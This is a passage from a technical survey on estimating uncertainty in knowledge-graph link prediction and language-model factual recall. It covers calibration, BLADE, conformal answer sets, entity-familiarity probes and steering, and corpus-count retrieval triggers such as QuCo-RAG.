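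The penalty is therefore slightly useful within an average relation but misleading across all the questions. The overall figure is the relevant one for a system that decides which of many mixed questions to answer. The average that weights each relation equally is more relevant to a curator who checks one relation at a time.

### Learned counts still help

Role support remains useful if a model learns how it relates to errors. Lee fitted error models on validation questions with known answers. The baseline estimates the chance of an error from the predictor's confidence and from how common the head, the predicted tail and the relation are. The extended model adds log(1 + count) for two counts, the number of times the head appeared in its role and the number of times the predicted tail appeared in its role. It can then learn separately whether each input raises or lowers the estimated chance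 of an error.

On CoDEx-S after further training, the counts lowered the selective risk at an 85% answer rate by 0.39 percentage points with logistic regression and by 0.46 points with a method based on decision trees. Each reduction amounts to about four more right answers among the 939 questions answered. The decision-tree results varied widely, with 16 more right answers in one run and one or two fewer in the others. The risk averaged over all answer rates fell in every run with both methods.

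The gains are small partly because an 85% answer rate leaves little room for improvement. With an accuracy of 44.35% on FB15k-237, even a perfect ranking would have a risk of 1 − 0.4435/0.85, or 47.8%. Logistic regression had a risk of 48.8% without the counts and 48.2% with them, so the counts removed more than half of the avoidable risk. At a 50% answer rate, the counts lowered the risk by 2.8 points, from 26.8% to 24.0%.

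The counts also improve stronger baselines. Lee gave logistic regression the relation's identity and, for ensembles, the disagreement between their members. Adding the counts lowered both the average selective risk and the Brier score in all 18 comparisons, though the average selective risk fell by only 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points with the stronger predictors. A separate yes-or-no flag for missing support adds no information, since a count of zero already implies it.

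Turning these rankings into a working threshold is harder. In one WN18RR test, Lee set thresholds so that the models would answer 85% of validation questions, then applied them to new questions. The decision-tree model without counts answered 83.7% of the new questions with a 47.0% error rate, while the model with counts answered 85.4% with a 48.0% error rate. The answer rates differ, so the comparison doesn't show which model ranks errors better.

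Using support as a strict filter is even riskier. When Lee restricted DistMult's predictions to tails with support, its accuracy rose from 10.6% to 25.8% on FB15k-237 but fell from 38.2% to 28.1% on WN18RR.

### An impossible accuracy figure

The revision also explains why Lee withdrew the claim that abstaining reduced errors by 43%. Version 2 reported 62.3% accuracy when the model answered every question and 78.4% when it answered only the 85% with the lowest uncertainty. These figures can't both be correct if the model's predictions were the same in each case.

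Suppose a model answers 623 of 1,000 questions correctly when it answers them all. Abstaining cannot add correct answers, so if the model skips 150 questions, the best case is that it would have got all 150 wrong. Its accuracy on the remaining 850 is then 623/850, or 73.3%. An accuracy of 78.4% would require about 666 correct answers, 43 more than the model gave. In general, if a is the accuracy on all questions and q is the fraction of questions answered, the accuracy on the answered questions cannot exceed a/q, or 1 if that is smaller.

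Version 2's figures imply that the error rate fell from 37.7% to 21.6%, a reduction of 43%. Abstention could at best lower it to 26.7%, a reduction of 29%. The reported figures could come from different models or question sets, but then the comparison would not measure the benefit of abstaining.

### Calibration when an absent triple may be true

Lee's error models learn from labels that treat unrecorded answers as wrong. *Evaluating the Calibration of Knowledge Graph Embeddings for Trustworthy Link Prediction* shows how much this assumption can distort confidence. The study tests four embedding models on predicting the relation between two entities, as in (Marie Curie, ?, Polonium), using a version of Freebase linked to Wikidata.

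A second step uses held-out triples to turn the raw plausibility scores into probabilities. The simplest method, Platt scaling, converts a score z to σ(az + b), where σ is the logistic function and a and b are fitted numbers. The study mostly uses vector scaling, which fits a multiplier and an offset for each relation and makes the probabilities sum to one.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the gap between average confidence and accuracy within bins of predictions grouped by confidence, averaged across bins and weighted by the number of predictions in each. Under the closed-world assumption, vector scaling lowered TransE's ECE from 0.795 to 0.026 and left no model above 0.031.

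For the open-world test, the researchers took predictions that were absent from the graph and had a confidence of at least 80%. Crowd workers checked 1,152 of these triples against Wikidata or Wikipedia. Even after vector scaling, only 55% of the predictions were true, and the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.296. One model was 96% confident in a triple that listed the game designer Shigeru Miyamoto as the architect of a video game.

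The rescaling was fitted to triples labeled false only because they were unrecorded, which may explain some of the overconfidence. The open-world questions were also harder, because they may have no right answer left to find, while every closed-world test question has a recorded one. Removing the recorded triples also removes many of the model's correct predictions from the sample.

More training data about a relation did not reliably improve calibration. The relation between a language and the countries where people speak it makes up 0.15% of the triples, and every model had an expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.04 on it. The relation between a place and the larger place containing it is 15 times as common, but every model had an ECE above 0.10 on it.

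In a separate experiment, workers who saw calibrated confidence chose the right relation 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.8% for those who did not, and they were 13% faster. But one of the five options was always correct, so the experiment did not test whether confidence helps people recognise that no correct answer is available.

### BLADE and the search for missing true triples

Shihab, Tamanna and colleagues (2026), in *BLADE*, model separately whether a triple is true and whether the graph records it. Let p be the probability that a triple is true and ρ the probability that the graph would record it if it were. Assuming that the graph never records false triples, the probability that an absent triple is true is

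p(1 − ρ) / (1 − pρ)

Suppose p is 0.6. If the graph records 90% of true triples of that kind, a triple's absence is strong evidence against it, and the triple's probability falls to 13%. If the graph records 20% of them, the probability falls only to 55%.

BLADE estimates ρ from the relation and from how many triples each entity has, but the graph reveals only the product of p and ρ. If half of a group of candidate triples are true and the graph records 80% of those, it contains 40% of the candidates. It would also contain 40% if 80% were true and it recorded half of them. An absent candidate would have a 17% chance of being true in the first case and a 67% chance in the second. BLADE therefore depends on its assumptions about recording, which the graph alone cannot confirm.

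The probability p comes from an embedding model that represents each entity as a Gaussian. A small "teacher" model, trained to reproduce plausibility ratings from the language model Llama 3 70B, also guides the embedding model's training. BLADE ranks absent triples for checking by multiplying the formula's result by the teacher's rating and by a factor that falls when repeated samples from the Gaussians disagree.

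Shihab and colleagues first tested this ranking by hiding true triples before training and mixing them with presumed false ones. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when the hidden triples rank near the top. Averaged over five graphs, the area was 0.722 for p alone, 0.805 after accounting for recording, and 0.863 for the full score. Triples that researchers hide may differ from those missing in practice, so a good result here does not guarantee that the ranking will find a graph's real gaps.

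BLADE's probabilities were also better calibrated than its competitors', although the advantage depends on the test. On FB15k-237, its ECE was 0.018 with ordinary swapped triples and 0.036 with false triples chosen to look plausible. On CoDEx-M, a larger version of CoDEx-S with manually verified false triples, BLADE's ECE was 0.032, compared with 0.049 after rescaling for RotatE, another embedding method.

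A final test used triples that were naturally absent. Three language models judged 4,000 candidates using archived text, and all three agreed with high confidence on 2,216. They supported 354 of these, or 16%. Among the 500 that BLADE ranked highest, they supported 240, or 48%. The researchers deliberately included candidates that their own models ranked highly, so the 16% does not estimate how many absent triples are true in general. Among randomly chosen candidates of a suitable type, the language models supported 5%.

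The accuracy of the language-model judges is less certain than it appears. In a check against 10,311 true and 10,311 false triples, each judge labeled exactly as many true triples as false ones "uncertain": 825 of each for one judge, 619 for another and 1,031 for the third. Real judgments would rarely match exactly. The counts also equal 8%, 6% and 10% of 10,311, rounded to whole numbers, so they look more like calculations from rounded rates than raw counts. The judges' results therefore need independent confirmation.

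### Conformal answer sets

Instead of attaching a probability to one answer, a system can return several. Zhu, Potyka and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Answer Set Prediction for Knowledge Graph Embedding*, use conformal prediction to choose a set that includes the true answer with a specified probability. The standard procedure works with almost any scoring method:

1. Set aside n recorded triples that the model did not train on, and turn each into a question.
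2. Measure how poorly the recorded answer to each question fits. For TransE, this could be the squared distance.
3. Choose the share of failures to tolerate, α. Sort the n distances from smallest to largest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. For a new question, return every entity whose distance is no greater than the threshold.

Suppose nine held-out answers have distances of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9, 1.1, 1.6, 2.0, 3.5 and 9.0, and the system may miss the answer 20% of the time. The threshold is the distance at position 10 × 0.8 = 8, which is 3.5. In the earlier TransE example, the distances for (Marie Curie, discovered, ?) were 0 for polonium, 1 for uranium and 25 for Warsaw, so the set would include polonium and uranium but not Warsaw.

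If the new question resembles the nine held-out ones, the distance of its true answer is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among the ten distances, so it ranks in the first eight at least 80% of the time. This guarantee holds even if the model is badly calibrated, although a poor model will need larger sets.

The size of the set is also an uncertainty signal. In an example from the University of Stuttgart's *New NAACL paper proposes a principled way to estimate the uncertainty*, a system has to complete "Alice is diagnosed with x", where x could be a common cold or lung cancer. If it needs many diagnoses to reach the required probability, it is more uncertain than if it needs only two. A set may be large because facts about Alice are missing or because the model is bad at this kind of question, and the size alone doesn't show which.

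The guarantee holds on average over questions, so it can hide failures on particular relations. If the sets include the answer for 95% of 900 birthplace questions but only 45% of 100 award questions, the average is still 90%. Zhu, Hernández and colleagues (2025), in *Predicate-Conditional Conformalized Answer Sets for Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, aim for a guarantee that holds for each relation.

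Rare relations may have too few held-out triples to set a useful threshold. A system that calculates a separate threshold for each relation needs at least nine held-out triples per relation to give a 90% guarantee. With eight, the required position in the sorted distances is 9 × 0.9 = 8.1, which rounds up to 9, but there are only eight distances. The only set that meets the guarantee then contains every entity in the graph.

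As with the UnKGCP intervals from Zhu and colleagues, the guarantee requires new questions to come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. A system that sets its threshold using data on well-documented people may miss the answer more often for people newly added to the graph, and the procedure would not detect the change.

An answer set is also limited to entities already in the graph. If the true answer is not among them, the system may still return a short list of wrong answers.

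## Entity familiarity inside language models

An ordinary language model has no variance for each entity, so researchers look for a counterpart to Lee's entity signal in the numbers a model computes while processing a question. If those numbers differ between well-known and unknown names, a system could detect an unfamiliar entity before the model starts its answer.

### Reading the activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called hidden activations, for every token. Researchers usually read these activations at the last token of the entity's name or of the whole question.

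A linear probe is the simplest way to read entity familiarity from a model's activations. Researchers collect activations for entities already labeled as known or unknown, then fit a weight for each activation value and an offset so that the weighted sum plus the offset separates the two groups. Suppose an entity's activations are (2, −1), the weights are (0.8, 0.5) and the offset is −0.3. The total is 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8, which a logistic function converts to a 69% chance that the entity is known.

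*Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) labels entities by whether they occur anywhere in a model's training text. A probe predicting these labels scored above 90% on models with more than 2 billion parameters.

Activation dispersion is a formula with no weights to fit. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, started from the idea that recalling a fact might activate a few neurons strongly, while making something up might spread the activity across many. If a_i is the activation of neuron i in one layer, its share of the activity is p_i = a_i² / Σ_j a_j², and the inverse participation ratio is

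IPR = Σ_i p_i²

Dividing 1 by the IPR gives the effective number of active neurons. Four equally active neurons have an IPR of 0.25, so the effective number is 4. If their activations are 3, 1, 1 and 1, the IPR is 0.58 and the effective number is 1.7. The method still needs some labeled entities, because Brzezinka used them to choose the best layer and to decide between the IPR and a similar measure based on entropy. Brzezinka also counted separation in either direction, so a high AUROC doesn't show whether familiar or unfamiliar names produce more concentrated activity.

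A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that breaks activations into parts. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and approximates each list of activations x with a few of them:

x ≈ b + Σ_j a_j d_j

Here d_j is the direction of feature j, a_j is how active the feature is, and b is a constant. Training minimises the squared error of this approximation plus a penalty for every active feature. Because only a few features are active at a time, people can often work out what each one responds to from the text that activates it. They can also add a multiple of d_j to the activations while the model runs, which is called steering, to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

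### Features for known and unknown entities

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to find familiarity features in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They tested the models on the attributes of basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then looked for features that, across all four types of entity, were active on known entities but rarely on unknown ones, or the reverse.

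The best such features were in the middle layers. In the 2-billion-parameter model, one was active on "Michael Jordan" and another on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". Features for unknown entities were also active more often on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff. This is a useful check because the titles are real, not invented to look odd.

Steering changed whether the chat version of the model refused to answer. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-entity feature, the smaller model refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as one about a well-known basketball player. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights sharply reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it otherwise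 declined to discuss.

The steering affects attention heads, the parts of the model that move information between tokens. Some of these heads normally carry an entity's attributes from its name to the place where the answer begins, and strengthening the unknown-entity feature made them attend less to the name. The steering was about twice the normal size of the activations, so the experiments show that the features can control refusals, but not how much they do so in ordinary use. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B.

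The labels in this study ignore the relation. Ferrando and colleagues discarded entities with exactly one right answer, and they counted a film with two right answers as known even if it also had several wrong ones. The features therefore correspond to entity familiarity, and the study provides no evidence about role support.

A separate feature predicted errors better, separating right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.732, which is useful but far from reliable. Ferrando and colleagues found it in the chat version of Gemma 2B, an older model, by comparing activations before right and wrong answers. The feature is also active on text about undisclosed or uncertain matters, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation.

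### A familiar name and an unknown fact

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default because a set of features that lead it to report insufficient information is active for any question. A known name, such as Michael Jordan's, activates other features that suppress this default. The name "Michael Batkin" doesn't, so the model declines to say which sport he plays. When Anthropic's researchers artificially activated the known-answer features, the model answered that Batkin plays chess.

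Anthropic reports that the same misfire can happen naturally when Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. In one example, when asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous deep-learning paper that he didn't write. Some of the known-entity features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. Suppressing them strongly enough made Claude decline to answer.

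This is the closest parallel to a novel context, since a familiar entity appears in a question whose answer the model can't supply. The guess was from the right field, so the model had some information about Karpathy beyond his name. But this is a case study and doesn't estimate how often such misfires cause errors. Nobody established that the training text lacked Karpathy's papers, so the model may have stored the right answer and failed to recall it, as Calderon and colleagues found for many facts.

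*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan et al., 2025) studies this kind of error on a larger scale. In its example, a model correctly completes "Barack Obama studied in the city of" with "Chicago", then gives the same answer for the city where Obama was born. Obama is strongly associated with Chicago in both cases, but Chicago is the wrong answer for the birthplace relation.

They tested Llama 3 8B on 12,293 questions built from Wikidata. To sort the errors, they blocked the flow of attention from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They called a wrong answer "associated" if the block changed the predictions more than it did for the average right answer, and "unassociated" otherwise. The model gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

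Existing detectors separated unassociated errors from right answers with AUROCs of about 0.86 to 0.93, but for associated errors the AUROCs were only 0.48 to 0.69. Refusal training also worked less well for associated errors, as the model learned to refuse 82% of the questions that led to unassociated errors but only 33% of those that led to associated ones.

Part of this gap follows from the labels, because associated errors are defined as errors where the model relied on the subject as heavily as it does when it answers correctly. However, changing the activations at the subject's name and at the end of the prompt, which the labels don't use, also had similar effects on associated errors and correct answers.

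Popularity probably contributes too. In the least-viewed third of the popularity scale, 94% of the answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors, compared with 34% and 14% in the most-viewed part. A detector that responds mainly to familiarity would do well on unassociated errors and poorly on associated ones. Cheang and colleagues grouped subjects by Wikipedia page views but did not hold popularity fixed when they compared detectors, so they can't separate the effect of popularity from that of the relation.

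### Recognition without reliable answers

Brzezinka's study of Bielik, a Polish model family, shows how far familiarity and accuracy can diverge. It tests four models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. For each of four entity types (athletes, cities, writers and musicians), it uses 42 well-known, 42 obscure and 42 invented names. The prompts ask who the person is, or what the place is, in one sentence.

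Dispersion separated well-known from invented names with AUROCs of 0.95 to 1.00, and a linear probe reached 0.99 to 1.00. These figures come from the best of many layers, so chance performance is higher than 0.5. When Brzezinka shuffled the labels and repeated the selection, the best layer reached about 0.70 to 0.74 in the top 5% of runs, well below the real results. Dispersion also separated well-known from obscure real names with AUROCs of 0.96 or higher, so the odd look of invented names can't explain the signal.

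The smallest model therefore had a nearly perfect familiarity signal, but it answered correctly in all five attempts for none of the 42 well-known athletes. The three larger models answered correctly all five times for 2, 10 and 19 athletes. The length limit had cut off some of the failed answers, and under a more lenient standard the counts for all four models were 6, 16, 24 and 33. Small models often identified the athlete correctly and then added false achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won.

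Among well-known athletes, the familiarity readouts did not consistently predict which ones the model would get wrong. In comparisons with at least eight athletes in each group, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.584 to 0.929, and the highest figure came from a comparison with only nine athletes with errors. The models refused only twice and hedged once in 2,520 answers, although a third of the questions were about invented athletes.

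### Popularity and Polish training text

Famous names are easy to tell apart from invented ones, so Brzezinka's *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether the signal increases gradually with popularity. Its dataset has 1,200 real Polish entities, spread evenly over ten bands of Wikipedia page views, and 240 invented ones. Brzezinka trained probes on twelve models to separate entities in the three most popular bands from the invented ones, then compared the probes' scores for all the real entities with their page views.

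The comparison uses Spearman's correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order.

| Family | Training | Models | Correlation with page views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik | Built for Polish | 4 | 0.35 to 0.57 |
| PLLuM | Further training on Polish text | 3 | 0.28 to 0.36 |
| Gemma-4 | Multilingual | 2 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3 | Multilingual | 3 | −0.01 to 0.11 |

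Size alone doesn't explain the pattern, since the correlation for Qwen3 stayed close to zero from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Comparing two PLLuM models with their base models gives better evidence. Further training on Polish text raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 in one and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the other. This fits the idea that familiarity depends on how much text about an entity was in a model's training data, but page views are only a proxy for how often a name occurs in that data.

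Training the probe on popular entities also makes its score depend more on popularity. This can't fully explain the popularity gradient, because probes trained the same way on the multilingual models showed almost none. Those probes still separated real from invented names, with AUROCs of 0.87 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.86 for Qwen3-14B. Some of this separation may come from spelling, since a classifier that used only the letters of the name reached 0.79.

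Accuracy also rose with popularity. Bielik-11B answered 6% of questions correctly in the least popular band and 68% in the most popular. Familiarity still helped predict errors in Bielik-11B and Qwen3-14B after Brzezinka controlled for page views and entity type, so the probe captures some information that page views don't.

### Steering refusals in Gemma-4

Of the largest models in the four families, only Gemma-4-12B ever refused to answer. It refused 44% of the time for real entities and 62% of the time for invented ones. But it refused more than half the time for real people and only 3% of the time for real cities, so its refusals seem to depend on caution about biographies as well as on familiarity.

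In the steering experiment, Brzezinka computed a familiarity direction by subtracting the average activations for obscure and invented athletes from the average for well-known ones. Subtracting enough of this direction in one layer raised the refusal rate for well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Adding it lowered the rate for obscure and invented ones from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of people it had no information about. Random directions of the same strength produced no refusals and often made the output nonsensical.

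Brzezinka built the direction from the same athletes used in the test and applied it throughout the answer, so the results may overstate its normal influence. Without steering, the familiarity score poorly predicted which obscure and invented athletes Gemma-4 would refuse to answer questions about, with an AUROC of about 0.6. Activations in later layers predicted those refusals almost perfectly. The familiarity direction can therefore control refusal, but something else seems to determine the outcome in many cases.

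### Comparison with detectors that read the answer

Brzezinka also compared the probe with four detectors that run only after the model has answered. Semantic entropy samples five answers, groups them by meaning and gives a higher score when they fall into many groups. The other three, MIND, EigenTrack and D²HScore, use activations from a single answer, and Brzezinka tested adapted versions of these three.

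The measure is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), the selective risk averaged over all answer rates, so lower is better. The last column below leaves out Gemma-4.

| Signal | Bielik-11B | Gemma-4-12B | Qwen3-14B | PLLuM-12B | Average | Average of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity probe | 0.701 | 0.712 | 0.923 | 0.852 | 0.797 | 0.825 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.697 | 0.381 | 0.944 | 0.811 | 0.708 | 0.817 |
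| MIND | 0.785 | 0.353 | 0.967 | 0.841 | 0.737 | 0.864 |
| EigenTrack | 0.712 | 0.383 | 0.964 | 0.909 | 0.742 | 0.862 |
| D²HScore | 0.728 | 0.405 | 0.986 | 0.972 | 0.773 | 0.895 |
| Error rate if all answered | 0.841 | 0.600 | 0.978 | 0.922 | 0.835 | 0.914 |

All four detectors that read the answer beat the probe on average, but most of their advantage comes from Gemma-4. The language model that judged the answers scored many of Gemma-4's refusals as correct. The paper gives the share as about 88% in one place, but its counts elsewhere imply 60%. When Brzezinka removed the refusals, Gemma-4's error rate rose to 90% and none of the signals ranked its errors well. Across the other three models, only semantic entropy beats the probe, by a small margin.

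A quarter of the questions concern invented entities, which Brzezinka trained the probe to detect, so the test suits the probe in that respect. For real entities alone, the probe's AUROC for predicting errors was 0.764 on Bielik-11B and 0.722 on PLLuM-12B, compared with 0.805 and 0.782 for semantic entropy. The probe did better than semantic entropy on Qwen3-14B, at 0.914 against 0.806, but that model was mostly right about only 7 of the 240 real entities.

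Brzezinka also reports that the probe outperformed popularity alone on Bielik, with AURCs of 0.662 and 0.606. Lower is better, so popularity actually did better by these figures, unless the paper lists them in reverse order. A better result for popularity alone wouldn't contradict the finding that familiarity adds information to page views, because a weaker signal can improve a stronger one when a system combines them.

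The probe's main practical advantage is that a system could use it to trigger a lookup before the model starts to answer, because the probe needs only one pass over the question.

### How close this comes to entity variance

Entity variance and these familiarity signals both concern the entity as a whole and seem to depend on how much training data mentions it. They both work best for picking out rare or unknown entities.

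Unlike a stored variance, a language model's activations change with the wording of the question, and researchers need labeled examples to find the familiarity signal in them. Activations at the end of a question can also contain information about the relation, so a probe there could in principle respond to role support too.

Brzezinka's experiments use one kind of question for each entity, so they can't show whether the probe's score depends only on the entity. If it does, the probe could miss novel contexts for the same reason as the frequency-based scores in Lee's theorem.

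Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, come closest to testing this. They asked about several relations for each of 3,669 films, songs, cities and football players, and labeled each fact separately. For Gemma 2 2B, about half of these entities (1,865) had a mix of known and unknown facts. A linear probe on the activations before the answer separated known from "forgotten" facts with an AUROC of 0.90. The labels are lenient, since a fact can count as known if the right tokens are among the model's 500 most likely predictions.

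An AUROC of 0.90 sounds like strong evidence that the probe responds to the relation, but entity familiarity could account for nearly all of it. The dataset has 7,380 known and 7,268 forgotten facts, about four per entity. Consider a score that ignores the relation and only sorts entities into wholly known, partly known and wholly forgotten. It ranks a known fact above a forgotten one in every pair, except that it ties when both facts come from partly known entities. Those entities have at most 7,460 facts, so ties are most common if half of these are known and half forgotten:

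3,730² / (7,380 × 7,268) = 0.26

If each tie counts as half, the AUROC is at least 1 − 0.26/2 = 0.87. A real probe would not sort the entities perfectly, so some of its success may still come from the relation. The pooled figure can't show whether it does, because at most 0.01% of all pairs in the dataset compare two facts about the same entity.

In one robustness test, Tamoyan and colleagues put other facts about the same entity before the question, and the probe's accuracy fell from 82% to 65%, the largest drop of any change they tried. Facts about different entities lowered it only to 75%. The probe may have mistaken an entity the prompt had just described for one the model knew well, but the extra facts could also have disturbed the activations in other ways.

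No published study appears to hold an entity's familiarity fixed while varying the relation. Such a study would compare facts that a model can and can't recall about the same entity, and adjust for some relations being harder than others. Without that adjustment, a probe could succeed just by learning that models recall cities' countries better than their populations.

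## Corpus counts and graph neighbours as signs of what a model knows

Activations are indirect evidence of what a model learned in training. If the training text is public, researchers can instead count how often it mentions an entity or a pair of entities together. If it isn't, they can ask the model about some facts in a knowledge graph and use its answers to estimate how much it knows about nearby entities.

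### Popularity and co-occurrence

Two studies from late 2022, both published at conferences in 2023, are the main historical evidence that language models are more accurate about things that appear often in their training text. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022, *When Not to Trust Language Models*) turned Wikidata triples with 16 relations into about 14,000 questions. They used the monthly Wikipedia page views of each question's subject as a proxy for how often the web mentions it. For almost every relation, models were more accurate about popular subjects. On the 4,000 questions with the least popular subjects, accuracy was 15% for a model with 6 billion parameters and 19% for a version of GPT-3.

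The relation mattered too, as models often named the right country even for obscure subjects, probably because the subject's name hinted at it. Mallen and colleagues therefore set a separate popularity threshold for each relation, and their system looked up information only for questions about subjects below it. With GPT-3, the best version answered 46.5% of the questions correctly, more than any system that always or never looked things up. But within a relation, the decision to look something up depends only on popularity, so this method can't identify popular people who rarely appear in that particular relation.

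Retrieval also did some harm. GPT-3 answered 17% of the questions correctly only when given a retrieved paragraph, but it answered another 10% correctly only without one.

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, used software to link the names in several training corpora to unique entities, then counted the documents that mention both the entity in a question and the entity in its answer. For a question about Dante's birthplace, these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The accuracy of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% on questions with about 10 such documents to over 55% on those with 10,000.

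A retraining experiment suggests that the documents cause the difference in accuracy. Kandpal and colleagues trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions with many relevant documents but changed little on those with few, which both models mostly got wrong.

Counting one entity was less informative than counting the pair. The single-entity count correlated with accuracy overall, but the correlation disappeared among questions whose two entities shared fewer than five documents. However, the pair count requires knowing the right answer, and a working system has only the model's own answer, which may be wrong.

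A low corpus count is less likely to mean that a fact is missing from newer models, because they have stored most rare facts but often fail to recall them. Reasoning before answering also narrows the gap in recall between rare and common facts. Calderon and colleagues found that it raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts by 20.1 points for the least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and by 11.3 points for the most-viewed fifth. Rare facts still make a harder test, and *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) builds its questions from them because leading models increasingly give the same answers to common questions.

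### How QuCo-RAG decides when to search

Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *QuCo-RAG*, use counts to decide when a language model should look something up. Earlier systems of this kind search when the model's own probabilities suggest uncertainty, which fails if the model is confidently wrong. QuCo-RAG relies on the public training corpus of OLMo-2, a family of open models, which contains about 4 trillion tokens. It works as follows:

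1. An extraction program lists the entities e_1, …, e_m in the question.
2. The system looks up how often each name occurs in the corpus. If the average is below 1,000, it searches Wikipedia with the original question and adds three passages to the prompt.
3. The language model writes one sentence of its answer.
4. A small model turns that sentence into triples. For each triple, the system counts the stretches of 1,000 tokens in the corpus that contain both the head and the tail.
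5. If any of these counts is zero, the system searches for the head and the relation, and the language model rewrites the sentence.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the answer is complete.

The rule in step 2, which can be called the entity check, is

search if (1/m) Σ_i freq(e_i) < 1,000

The rule in step 5, the pair check, is

search if min cooc(h, t) < 1

where cooc(h, t) is the count from step 4 and the minimum is over all the triples in the sentence. The pair check uses the minimum because a single unsupported claim is enough to make a sentence wrong.

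One test question asks for the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*. Without retrieval, the model named the wrong director, Igor Maslennikov. In QuCo-RAG, the film's title was rare enough to trigger a search, and the model then correctly named Xawery Żuławski. It next named his mother as Anna Żuławski. Those two names never occur together in the corpus, so the system searched for "Xawery Żuławski mother" and the model corrected the answer to Małgorzata Braunek. DRAGIN, an earlier system that relies on the model's own uncertainty, accepted the wrong director and searched for Maslennikov's mother.

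### Comparison with entity variance and role support

The entity check is the closest counterpart to entity variance. Both depend on how much training data mentions an entity, and both ignore the relation. Both also average across entities, so a common entity can hide a rare one. If a question names one entity with 40 mentions and another with 50,000, the average is 25,020 and the system doesn't search. Using the minimum would avoid this, but in Min and colleagues' tests it made almost no difference to accuracy.

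The pair check and role support both raise an alarm when a co-occurrence count is zero, but the pair check counts the head with the tail, while role support counts an entity with a relation. Min and colleagues leave out the relation because its wording ("employed by", "worked at") varies more than names do.

The two signals can therefore disagree. Suppose the toy graph about Marie Curie also contains the triple (Pierre Curie, birthPlace, Paris), and that both signals use only this graph:

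| Claim | True? | Pair check | Role support |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Marie Curie, birthPlace, Poland) | Yes | Accepts it, because citizenOf joins the pair | Flags it, because Poland is never a birthplace |
| (Marie Curie, discovered, Warsaw) | No | Accepts it, because birthPlace joins the pair | Flags it, because nobody discovered Warsaw |
| (Pierre Curie, birthPlace, Warsaw) | No | Flags it, because nothing joins the pair | Accepts it, because both roles occur |

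A pair count also more directly reflects whether the training data ever stated the fact, while role support reflects whether it stated similar facts. In Lee's experiments, the test triples were not in the training data, so a pair count would often have been zero even for the right answer.

### Gains in accuracy

Min and colleagues tested QuCo-RAG on 1,000 questions from each of two benchmarks of multi-step questions. The table gives exact match, the percentage of answers that exactly match a reference answer. The best alternative is the strongest of several other systems, including one that never searches.

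| Model | 2WikiMultihopQA, best alternative | 2WikiMultihopQA, QuCo-RAG | HotpotQA, best alternative | HotpotQA, QuCo-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 25.3 | 32.7 | 29.7 | 35.3 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 29.7 | 41.7 | 29.7 | 35.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 37.4 | 46.8 | 30.8 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 35.9 | 50.0 | 38.6 | 41.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5 | 38.4 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.0 | 64.6 | 40.1 | 48.2 |
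| GPT-5-chat | 51.0 | 59.7 | 42.9 | 48.4 |

The gains are 5.3 to 12.0 points for the OLMo-2 models and 2.7 to 14.1 points for the others.

The pair check contributes more than the entity check. With OLMo-2-7B on 2WikiMultihopQA, removing the entity check lowered exact match from 32.7 to 30.2, and removing the pair check lowered it to 27.6. The entity check alone still did better than searching once for every question, which scored 23.7.

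When both checks were running, the frequency threshold for counting a question as rare had little effect. Exact match stayed between 32.2 and 32.7 as the threshold rose from 1,000 to 10 million. The entity check triggers a search for about 75% of the questions at a threshold of 1,000, and would do so for at least 89% at 10 million.

Results broken down by entity frequency give better evidence for the pair check. If the average frequency of a question's entities is above 1,000, the entity check never triggers a search, so any gain must come from the pair check and the searches that follow it. For the 108 questions with averages above 5,000, exact match was 25.9 without retrieval, 27.8 with a search after every sentence, and 42.6 with QuCo-RAG. Pair counts can therefore help with questions about common entities, which a signal based only on entity frequency would not flag.

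These gains don't measure detection alone, because the systems also search differently. QuCo-RAG leaves the suspect name out of its query, while some alternatives search for the wrong name. QuCo-RAG also searched 2.61 times per question on 2WikiMultihopQA with OLMo-2-7B, compared with 1.39 for the best alternative. A cleaner test would compare QuCo-RAG with a version that uses the same kind of query and searches equally often, but after randomly chosen sentences.

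### Borrowing another model's corpus

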